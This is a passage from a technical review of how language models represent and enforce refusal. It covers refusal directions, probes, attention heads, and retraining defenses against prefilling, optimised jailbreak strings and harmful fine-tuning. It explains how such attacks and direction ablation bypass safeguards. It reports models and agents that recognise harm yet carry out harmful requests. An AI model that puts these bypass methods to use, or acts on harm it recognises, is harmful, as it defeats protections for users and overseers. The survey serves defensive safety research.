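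Li and Liu tested whether the gaps survive further training. They trained models to refuse requests with four of their additions, then tested four other additions and searched for new ones. The gaps persisted in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which still failed to refuse 63.8% of requests with the additions left out of training and 56.2% with the new ones. The new additions came from an almost entirely different pool of tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the gaps nearly vanished, with failure rates of 1.5% and 0%. Li and Liu used only one training setup and started from finished models, so their results don't show whether the original gaps would return if a developer repeated the safety training from the base model.

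To test directly whether likelihood predicts gaps in refusal, researchers could write many versions of each of a few hundred harmful requests, keeping the meaning the same, and record each version's perplexity, refusal margin and rate of harmful answers. The versions should range from plain English to rare languages, and researchers should check that the model understands them. Comparing versions of the same request would control for how harmful the request is. If likelihood is a useful guide, perplexity should predict which versions get harmful answers, and the relationship should hold in copies of the model trained with different random seeds. The results on tense suggest that the relationship would be weak among ordinary English wordings, where versions with similar perplexity can have very different rates of harmful answers.

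## What the model's internal refusal signals show

Output probabilities don't show why a model refuses one wording of a request but gives a harmful answer to another. The model may not have detected that the second wording was harmful, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.

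### A direction for refusal

A transformer represents each token of its text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector has 1,536 numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version. Each layer adds to these vectors, and the model computes the logits for the next token from the last token's final vector. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in a vector. Projecting a vector onto a direction gives a single number that measures how strongly the vector contains that pattern.

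Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, then subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

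Averaging cancels most of the variation between individual instructions and leaves the difference between the harmful and harmless sets. This gives a candidate direction for each layer and token position, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal with little effect on other behaviour. In all 13 open-weight models they tested, released in 2023 and 2024, removing the chosen direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

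Refusal in these models therefore depends heavily on one dimension out of thousands. The signal is also present before the answer begins, so it can explain changes in the first-token margin. In Qwen 1.8B (2023), the signal stayed high when Arditi and colleagues added random text to harmful instructions, but an optimised string of the same length lowered it to about the level of harmless instructions. Attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, were also affected. The heads that contribute most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the optimised string. This analysis covered only one optimised string and one small model.

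Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, and that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Their method can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused.

### More than one direction

Later work found that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimising their effect on refusal instead of averaging activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families (2024), they found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination

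r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ zero or positive and at least one positive

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although more of the directions in a cone had weak effects as the number of dimensions grew.

Two directions can be at right angles without being separate mechanisms. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute from the altered activations, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that the second direction then weakened too. They therefore looked for directions where removing one doesn't change another's strength at any layer, and found several, each weaker than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect than removing fewer, which suggests that they contribute to refusal in partly different ways.

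The search optimised all the directions towards the same sample answers, which came from applying the original averaged direction. Wollschläger and colleagues note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. A direction that can control refusal also isn't necessarily one the model normally uses.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B (2024), the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

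These results are compatible if the directions share a component. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part and a part unique to it, where every part has length 0.71 and is at right angles to the others. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but adding either one pushes the model equally far along the shared part. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure when they broke the activations down into smaller features. Many kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and other features were specific to a style or subject. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on incomplete or unsupported requests, so those refusals do not depend entirely on that direction.

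The choice of example prompts seems to affect the refusal direction less than the kind of refusal does. *RAS* (2026) reports that refusal directions from different sets of safe and unsafe prompts in a Llama model had an average cosine similarity of 0.939.

### How training shapes the signal

Refusals may have a low-dimensional signal inside the model because their wording is so repetitive. If every refusal in the training data opens with "I", the first-token gradients from different requests point in nearly the same direction.

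*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tests this by pairing 80 harmful prompts with refusals that had 1 to 16 different first tokens. It measures the stable rank of the gradients, which is roughly the number of directions they effectively use. The stable rank rose with the number of different first tokens at every layer examined, but it levelled off quickly at the last layer and grew more in the middle layers.

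A simple case shows why the stable rank levels off at the last layer. If the model gives nearly all its probability to one other token and *m* refusal openings are equally common, the stable rank at the logits is 2m/(m + 1). It is 1 for a single opening, 1.33 for two and 1.88 for 16, and it never reaches 2. The experiment measured gradients on a frozen model, so it shows what training would push towards but doesn't test how a trained model turns out. The paper also reports that training on more varied openings can make it harder to disable refusal by removing one direction.

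The refusal direction also varies with the training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning on refusals, a preference method called ORPO, and fine-tuning on written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful. The experiments started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Gemma-2-9B (2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025) and used matched data. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning on refusals and from ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training on reasoning.

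The paper describes a trilemma in which none of the three methods tested achieved all three properties: spreading refusal over many components, keeping it separate from general ability, and leaving it easy to correct with small edits. Tests of three methods on models of 8 to 9 billion parameters can't establish a general trade-off. But the results mean that two models with the same refusal rate can refuse through different internal mechanisms, and may therefore fail under different attacks.

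### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

To distinguish harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, so those for an accepted harmful instruction were closer to those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply.

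Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals have different effects in Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3 (2024) and Qwen2 (2024). After each instruction, they asked the model whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

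The first result is strong evidence because the model moved towards a word that normally signals agreement, which a general push towards refusing can't explain. The second is weaker because "No" is a refusing word, so a general push towards refusing would also keep the answer at "No", whether or not the model's judgement of harm changed.

Some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. The harmfulness signal also changed little when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, even though such training quickly stops models from refusing. A detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

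Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, traced the directions for recognising harm and for refusing through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Mistral 7B v0.2 (2023) and Qwen2.5-7B (2024). The cosine similarity between the two directions was about −0.9 in early layers and close to that of random directions in deep layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise harm without this triggering a refusal.

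Their steering experiment supports this claim much more strongly for Llama than for the other two models. They strengthened the recognition signal on 100 ambiguous prompts and counted how often each model interpreted the prompts as harmful.

| Model | Harmful interpretation (%) | Share of these refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 74 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 93.8 |

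Llama usually answered with a warning. In Mistral and Qwen, stronger recognition still nearly always led to refusal on these prompts.

The model can also fail to recognize that a request is harmful. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B under three kinds of successful jailbreak. Before the answer began, attacks that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. Attacks that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, which suggests that the refusal signal alone does not determine whether the model refuses.

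The signals returned once the model had started answering, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for code. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change its response. However, they measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look stronger than it would at a typical token.

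### Restarting the assistant's turn

Zhang and colleagues used linear probes to study whether a model recognizes harm while writing a harmful answer. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and compares it with a threshold. The researchers paused answers every 25 tokens and inserted the assistant header, the few template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. They trained one probe on the activations at the header and another on those at the last token the model had written.

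The header probe distinguished harmful answers from benign ones with more than 99.5% validation accuracy in every model family tested. The probe at the last written token did substantially worse. In Llama 3.1 8B (2024), harmful and benign cases overlapped before the answer began and became easier to separate at the header as the answer grew longer, as would be expected if evidence of harm builds up in the text.

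Re-inserting the header also often brought back the refusal. When the models could then generate up to 20 tokens, most well-aligned ones refused more than 95% of the time at every depth tested. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) had rarely refused after long prefills, but with the header re-inserted it refused more than 95% of the time after a 500-token prefill. A distilled DeepSeek model (2025) refused less often, although the probe still detected the harm nearly every time.

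A model can therefore recognize harmful text late in an answer even if safety training changed its output mainly at the first few tokens. But the recovery doesn't show that safety training affected the later tokens. The header puts the model back at the first token of an answer, where refusal training had its largest effect, and makes the harmful text part of the earlier conversation. The model can then refuse with its usual opening, without having to stop mid-sentence.

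The high accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because the 60,000 validation examples came from about 3,000 conversations, with some 20 positions in each, and so are far from independent. The probe also worked on four other sets of harmful requests, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. It raised few false alarms on ordinary tasks, but most of those were mathematics, code and general knowledge, which are easy to tell from instructions for a crime.

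### Attention heads for continuing and refusing

If a model can recognise harm and still continue, something must outweigh the refusal signal. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for competing attention heads under a jailbreak that exploits the model's tendency to continue text. They switched off individual heads that seemed important, and called a head a safety head if the attack then succeeded more often or a continuation head if it succeeded less often.

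They next amplified the heads' outputs fivefold in the aligned Llama-2-7B (2023). The table gives the attack success rate in percent on three sets of harmful requests.

| Heads amplified | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| One safety head | 11.7 | 21.0 | 41.0 |
| Three safety heads | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| One continuation head | 53.9 | 53.0 | 88.0 |
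| Three continuation heads | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |

Continuation heads and safety heads had opposite effects on every benchmark, as the competition account predicts. A single continuation head had a larger effect than a single safety head. On AdvBench, the continuation head multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 6, while the safety head divided them by about 1.4.

This is a more specific version of the idea that models continue whatever passage they are in. The evidence for it is also narrower, since it comes from one kind of jailbreak and answers of at most 32 tokens. Amplifying a head fivefold pushes it well outside its normal range, so the results don't measure how much each head contributes in ordinary use. Deng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B (2024) and found that its safety heads behaved differently from Llama's.

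### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have many more tokens to recognise harm before they answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), Yin, Leong and colleagues trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the chain of thought. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted refusal score rose to about the level seen in well-aligned models, stayed there, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The better-aligned Phi-4-reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3 (both 2025) showed little or no drop.

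Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that lower the refusal score. Switching off the strongest 3% brought the attack success rate below 10%. They acknowledge that such edits can damage other abilities and that models can partly compensate for the edits.

They also chose training examples by the size of the drop. Training on 700 such examples lowered the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% for a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters (2025). Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples lowered it to 2.5%. A model that needs so little data to start refusing could probably already recognize much of what it should refuse. A comparison with 700 random examples would show whether choosing by the drop made the difference.

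Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied the same distilled Llama model by a different method. They took requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning, cut its chains of thought at successive sentences, and let it finish from each point ten times. The outcome was often settled after the first sentence. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

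This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model intends to refuse until the last moment. If the first sentence has already settled that the model will comply, a high probe score later in the reasoning can't reflect an intention to refuse. It may reflect the harmful subject instead. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones, so it could have learned to detect either refusal or harmful subject matter. However, the two studies used different requests, and the early decisions may not be typical, since the outcome became settled more gradually in gpt-oss-20b (2025).

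Refusal in reasoning models also seems to depend less on a single direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing the direction worked less reliably on the four reasoning models they tested than on ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced the reasoning models' performance on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

### What a probe can prove

An accurate probe shows that the activations at a given position contain information about harm that a weighted sum can extract. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model uses this information, or whether the probe detects harm rather than something that tends to accompany it, such as a subject or a style of writing.

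A model can internally distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones and still comply with the harmful ones. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and benign prompts, in standard deviations, for 14 models. Messenger then compared this distance with how often each model complied with 20 harmful requests. The correlation was −0.546, so the distance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in compliance between models. One version of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to remove its refusals, had a distance of 5.45 and complied 97% of the time. If the activations for harmful and benign prompts follow bell curves with equal spread, a probe on that model would classify prompts correctly 99.7% of the time.

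Changing a signal and observing the result gives stronger evidence than detecting the signal with a probe. *SafeDepth* (2026) uses both methods. A probe could detect harmful intent in the middle layers, yet changing the computation in later layers could reverse whether the final answer was safe. However, an intervention shows only that a signal can affect the output, because it may push the activations to values that never occur in normal use.

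### A thin link or thin training

These findings could mean that safety training is weak throughout the model, or that the model's recognition of harmful requests is robust but has only a weak effect on its output. In the second case, strengthening that effect should restore refusal.

Chua and colleagues (2024) tried this by fine-tuning models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would both be active on harmful requests, before the answer and during its first 32 tokens. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 for Qwen2.5-7B. This supports the thin-link reading, but the training also strengthened the harmfulness signal and included ordinary examples of refusal, so better recognition could account for some of the drop.

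The same gap appears in the behaviour of AI agents. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-operating agents on tasks where they could recognise the harm only by combining facts from different screens. The agents carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions. When asked separately, they said to stop for 81% to 89% of the harmful actions they carried out. Agents without a chain of thought were much worse at recognising harm. They said to stop on 62% to 73% of harmful tasks, but also on 38% to 44% of nearly identical harmless ones.

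The thin-link reading fits best when the harm is plain, either in the request or in text the model has already written. It fits poorly when the request is disguised, because some attacks suppress the model's recognition of harm before the answer begins. When the signal returns, the model is already writing the harmful answer, and stopping partway through is what its training covers least.

It is also unclear how much of the recognition comes from safety training. A base model's training data includes a great deal of text about crime and danger, so the model might separate harmful text from harmless text without safety training. Messenger's results suggest otherwise, since the distance in base models and models trained on data without refusals was only 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations, which corresponds to a probe accuracy of about 60% to 76%. But that was at the end of short prompts, where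 recognition is hardest. Running the header test on a base model after hundreds of tokens of harmful text would show whether safety training taught the model to recognise harm or only gave it a position at which to refuse.

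## Whether retraining the later tokens makes refusal hold

Re-inserting the assistant header gives a model a second chance to refuse late in an answer. Developers could instead train the model to stop on its own. This would also test whether attacks succeed because safety training barely changed the model's probabilities for later tokens. If that explanation is right, changing those probabilities should make the attacks fail. Attacks that exploit requests the training never covered should work about as well as before.

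### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues built training examples that no person would naturally write. Each one combines a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. The model receives the request and the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, and training minimises

−log P(r | x, h₁ … h_k)

so the model learns to break off and refuse. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part. In half of the examples *k* is zero, which makes them ordinary refusals. In the other half *k* is a random number from 1 to 100.

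Qi and colleagues had no access to Meta's original alignment data, so they further trained the finished Llama-2-7B (2023) on 256 such triplets. Four fifths of each batch consisted of harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep its other behaviour the same.

The retraining greatly increased the model's divergence from the base model at the later tokens of harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after retraining.

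| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 prefilled tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised string, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised string, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

Every attack became less successful, as the explanation predicts. The success rate of prefilling fell by a factor of 13 to 18, while that of optimised strings on HEx-PHI only halved. If these strings worked only by producing a complying opening, their success rate should have fallen to 2% or 3%, a drop about as large as the one for prefilling. The string stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it may also influence the later tokens. The test was demanding, because Qi and colleagues optimised new strings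 against the retrained model and reported the three most successful of ten runs.

The result for the decoding-settings attack is harder to interpret. The attack samples answers at many temperatures and truncation levels and keeps the most harmful one. Retraining could have made the model less likely to start by complying, since half of the examples were ordinary refusals, or better at recovering when it does. Only prefilling distinguishes these explanations, because it supplies the complying opening and so tests only recovery.

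### A control with ordinary refusals

Any extra safety training might make a model more robust, so the test needs a control. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* provides one by training three copies of the aligned Llama-2-7B on the same 256 requests. One copy learned ordinary refusals, the second learned to refuse after the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer, and the third learned to refuse after a 50-token harmful passage inserted into a refusal.

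For the third copy, the training program tried 32 random positions in each refusal and chose the one where the model was most likely to go on with the harmful passage. It scored each position by

(average log-probability per token of the harmful continuation) − (highest average log-probability per token among four stock refusals)

and trained the model to refuse from the position with the highest score. The model therefore practised where it was currently weakest. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

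| Training | Prefilled, 50 tokens | Prefilled, 100 tokens | Inserted, 50 tokens | Inserted, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| Harmful openings | 9.0 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 34.3 |
| Harmful insertions | 11.0 | 21.2 | 3.4 | 5.9 |

The copy trained on ordinary refusals remained highly vulnerable, so extra safety data alone can't explain why the other two improved. They improved because of where in the answer their refusals began. This is the strongest evidence that shallow training causes the failures under prefilling.

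Training on openings also helped against insertions, but less. Training on insertions protected against both prefills and insertions, even though its examples always had some refusing text before the harmful passage. The pattern for insertions was the same in two other models. After training on openings, 50-token insertions succeeded 23.7% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and 17.0% against Gemma-2-9B (2024), compared with 2.5% and 2.1% after training on insertions. But a 50-token prefill succeeded more often against the Gemma copy trained on insertions (18.1%) than against the one trained on openings (13.5%), so neither kind of example fully replaces the other.

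Models also recovered less often when the harmful passage was longer than those in training. For the Llama 3.1 8B copy trained on openings, lengthening the prefill from 50 to 100 tokens raised the attack success rate from 4.2% to 29.0%.

Searching for refusal phrases somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because both kinds of retraining teach the model to start again with such a phrase, while the control copy could return to its refusal without one. But the scoring method can't explain the whole effect, because Qi and colleagues found a similar drop under prefilling when they used GPT-4 as the judge.

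The copy trained on insertions also did well against attacks on the prompt. On 200 requests from another benchmark, optimised strings succeeded against it 2.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the original model. The comparison left out the other two copies, so it doesn't show whether the insertions were responsible.

### After 500 harmful tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B (2024) trained with Qi and colleagues' method. After a 500-token harmful prefill, five times longer than any used in Qi and colleagues' own training, it refused 47.0% to 61.3% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused almost none. Re-inserting the header without any retraining worked better, producing refusal rates of 79.2% to 93.6%. Retraining therefore taught the model to act on only part of the harm it could already detect.

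Retraining barely helped Gemma against attacks that reworded the request. One such automated attack succeeded 94% of the time on the retrained model and 92% on the original. Recovery examples pair harmful text with a plainly harmful request, so they may teach the model little about harmful text that follows a disguised request. Retraining did make Llama-2-7B more robust to attacks on the prompt, but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

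These results fit the original prediction fairly well. Deeper training greatly reduces failures caused by bypassing the opening of the response, and has a smaller, less consistent effect on failures caused by the wording of the request.

### A penalty for failing to turn back

Young derives a training objective that would produce this kind of recovery. His zero-gradient theorem implies that ordinary training gives no signal once an answer's harm is settled, so he adds a term that does. It uses a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that suggest the model is turning back. The penalty is

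μ · average over harmful openings of Σ γ^(t−1) · [1 − P(recovery token at position t)]

where μ sets the overall strength and γ, at most 1, can make the penalty weaker at later positions. The usual divergence penalty stays in place.

Beyond the point where harm is settled, this objective has an exact solution. If *p* is the probability of a recovery token, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the optimal model satisfies

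new log-odds = base log-odds + μγ^(t−1)

Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of producing a recovery token, or log-odds of −4.6. A shift of 5 raises the log-odds to 0.4, a probability of about 60%. The divergence from the base model at that position is then 2.1.

The same shift does much less when recovery is rarer, raising a probability of 0.01% to only 1.5%. γ also matters a great deal over long answers. With μ at 5 and γ at 0.99, the shift at the hundredth token is 1.8, which raises a probability of 1% to 6%. At the five-hundredth token, the shift is 0.03, which leaves the probability almost unchanged.

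Young reports no experiments, but Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. On AdvBench, Gemma-2-9B refused within 50 tokens after a 500-token prefill 0.4% of the time before retraining and 58.1% after retraining. If each of the 50 tokens had the same independent chance of starting a refusal, that chance rose from about 0.008% to 1.7%, a shift of about 5.4 in log-odds and slightly more than in the worked case. Even a shift of this size can leave two in five requests without a refusal, because the original chance was so small.

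Young also proves that if the base model's chance of recovery is never below some minimum, the trained model's chance is at least the shifted version of that minimum. With γ equal to 1 and a large enough μ, the chance of recovery stays at or above a chosen level, however long the harmful opening is. But this guarantee covers only the kinds of opening used in the penalty, so a model trained on harmful openings would have no guarantee for harmful insertions.

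A model can also produce a recovery token without refusing. Young's examples of these tokens include the ambiguous "I", so a model could lower the penalty by producing such words more often and then continuing with the harmful answer. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by training the model on the whole refusal.

Young expects a trade-off between depth and general ability, since the total divergence grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and answers get longer. This may overstate the loss of ability in ordinary use, because the divergence arises after harmful openings, which an aligned model rarely writes. In the toy tree, teaching the model to turn back after a harmful opening added only 0.035 to the divergence over whole answers. Any loss of ability would more likely come from shared weights, because an update that changes the model's behaviour after harmful text also affects its other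 answers.

### Penalising what the base model prefers

Bach and colleagues call their method targeted completion. They had reduced prefilling attacks by lowering the logits of tokens that the base model favoured, and targeted completion builds a similar correction into the model's parameters. In harmful contexts, the program finds the 100 tokens whose logits in the base model most exceed those in the aligned model, and penalises the square of their logits in the model being trained. The model also learns to match a "teacher" whose logits exaggerate the effect of the original safety training:

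teacher = 1.2 · aligned − 0.2 · base

If safety training raised a token's logit by 3, for example, the teacher raises it by another 0.6.

Bach and colleagues trained on the HEx-PHI requests and a set of mathematics problems, and tested on AdvBench. The table gives the success rate of prefilling attacks in percent, except in the last two columns, which give a harmfulness score (lower is better) after further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

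| Model | Prefilling: original | Prefilling: retrained | Fine-tuned: original | Fine-tuned: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 23.0 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 90.1 | 14.8 | 25.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 85.9 | 44.3 | 24.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 96.1 | 16.4 | 10.7 | 4.7 |

Targeted completion helped every model, but Qwen2.5-7B still gave a harmful answer to 44.3% of the prefilled requests. Bach and colleagues compared targeted completion with Qi and colleagues' simpler recovery examples on Llama-2-7B, where it did little better. Recovery examples reduced the rate of harmful answers to prefilled requests to 0.8%, and both methods scored 4.4 after fine-tuning. For optimised strings, the rates were 1.6% with recovery examples and 0.4% with targeted completion, a difference well within the variation between runs. Llama-2-7B was also the easiest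 of the four models to fix, so a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B would be more informative.

The penalty is a strange choice because squaring a logit penalises its distance from zero, which has no special meaning when only differences between logits affect the probabilities. The penalty lowers a logit of 4 and raises one of −4, although the aim is to make all of these tokens less likely. The teacher doesn't have this problem, so it may be responsible for much of the improvement. Training with each part alone would test this.

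Bach and colleagues also conclude that their method makes models reason more about safety. Under prefilling, the number of Qwen3-8B's answers that were safe and contained such reasoning rose from 9 to 196, out of 384. But most of this increase came with the rise in safe answers overall, from 15 to 321. The share of safe answers that contained such reasoning hardly changed, from 60% to 61%.

### Moving the decision before the reply

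Ma and colleagues' ShallowDefend method takes the opposite approach. If a few tokens determine the rest of the answer, a developer can use them to make the model assess the request and decide explicitly before it replies.

This format makes the training reward simple. Ma and colleagues generated multi-turn conversations from requests they already knew to be harmful or harmless. The model received a reward of 1 if its decision in the last turn was correct and a reply followed, and 0 otherwise, so no judge model had to read the reply. They used equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations to discourage the model from refusing everything.

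The results in the table are percentages. The safety columns show the share of safe answers, first averaged over five sets of multi-turn attacks and then for the one set that people wrote. The last two columns show how often the model refused harmless requests on two benchmarks.

| Model | Version | Safe, average | Safe, human attacks | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
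| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Original | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| | Format only | 66.3 | 44.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
| | Format and training | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | Original | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| | Format only | 71.8 | 46.9 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| | Format and training | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 | 56.8 |

These gains matter because multi-turn attacks are a weak point for defences that focus on the first few words of an ordinary answer. Human-written attacks remained the hardest. A second version, which used a judge model's verdict on the reply as the reward and allowed the model to redirect the user, did better than the first on these attacks for Llama (71.1%) but worse for Qwen3-8B (63.1%).

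The method seems to work because of the explicit decision. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision from the format and kept the assessment, Llama's safety fell on every benchmark, and against human attacks it fell below the original model's. Removing the assessment and keeping the decision lowered safety much less. Training only the tokens up to the decision, and not the reply, also worked, though it led to somewhat more needless refusals.

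Training can therefore make refusal more robust without deep changes throughout the reply. But the protection still depends on a short stretch of text. Replacing the model's decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the replacement, so someone who controls the output could still steer the model, even though training had made the reply itself more resistant. The attacks were fixed scripts that didn't adapt to the model's answers, and Ma and colleagues leave adaptive attackers as an open problem.

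### What survives further fine-tuning

Retraining is of limited use if later fine-tuning undoes its effect. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their retrained Llama-2-7B on the same data they had used on the original. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the retrained model's attack success rate on plain requests was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it was 55.2%, compared with 88.9%. Retraining thus protected the model fairly well against accidental damage, but only to a limited extent against deliberate damage.

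Zhang and colleagues found that refusals collapsed much faster with harmless data. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut the retrained Gemma-2-9B's refusals after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. The two studies used different models and data, and Qi and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model differently, giving it plain requests with no prefill. Fine-tuning on harmless data probably leaves the model's tendency to open with a refusal mostly intact but quickly removes its newer habit of refusing partway through a response. If so, a developer who tested only plain requests would miss the loss.

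The provider of a fine-tuning service can also restrict how far the model's opening tokens move. Qi and colleagues did this in 2024 with a loss that reduces the gradient on a token as its probability rises above its value in the aligned model. If fine-tuning has multiplied a token's probability by *r*, its gradient has the weight

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where β sets the strength of the constraint at that position. They used a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once the probability of the third token has risen tenfold, its weight is 0.02, so training almost stops changing it. A later token with the same rise keeps a weight of 0.89.

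They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common technique called warm-up. The table shows the two changes separately for the original aligned Llama-2-7B, again with attack success rates in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Neither | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
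| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The constraint made most of the difference on harmful examples. On dialogue summaries, it did almost nothing by itself, and warm-up alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. This fits Qi and colleagues' hypothesis that harmless data cause damage through unusually large early updates, but it also means a developer could prevent much of that damage with an ordinary learning-rate schedule.

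The constraint has to apply mainly to the opening. When Qi and colleagues used the weak setting at every position, attack success after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 86.2%. The strong setting at every position reduced it to 0.5%, but the model learned its new tasks less well. The drop in performance was moderate for database queries and dialogue summaries and severe for mathematics problems, where accuracy was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4% with the constraint on the opening. Smaller changes also correlated with better safety in *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) and *DataShield* (2026), which is consistent with these results.

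Protecting only the opening of an answer is not enough, because a harmful passage can also begin later. The constraint is very weak after the fifth token, so it would probably do little to preserve a retrained model's ability to switch to refusing that late in an answer.

Developers can also try to repair a model after fine-tuning. When Bach and colleagues applied targeted completion to a fine-tuned model, prefilling attacks succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% for three methods designed to preserve safety. The rate before any fine-tuning was 47.4%, so the repair returned the model to about its original, poor level of protection.

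### The cost in usefulness and needless refusals

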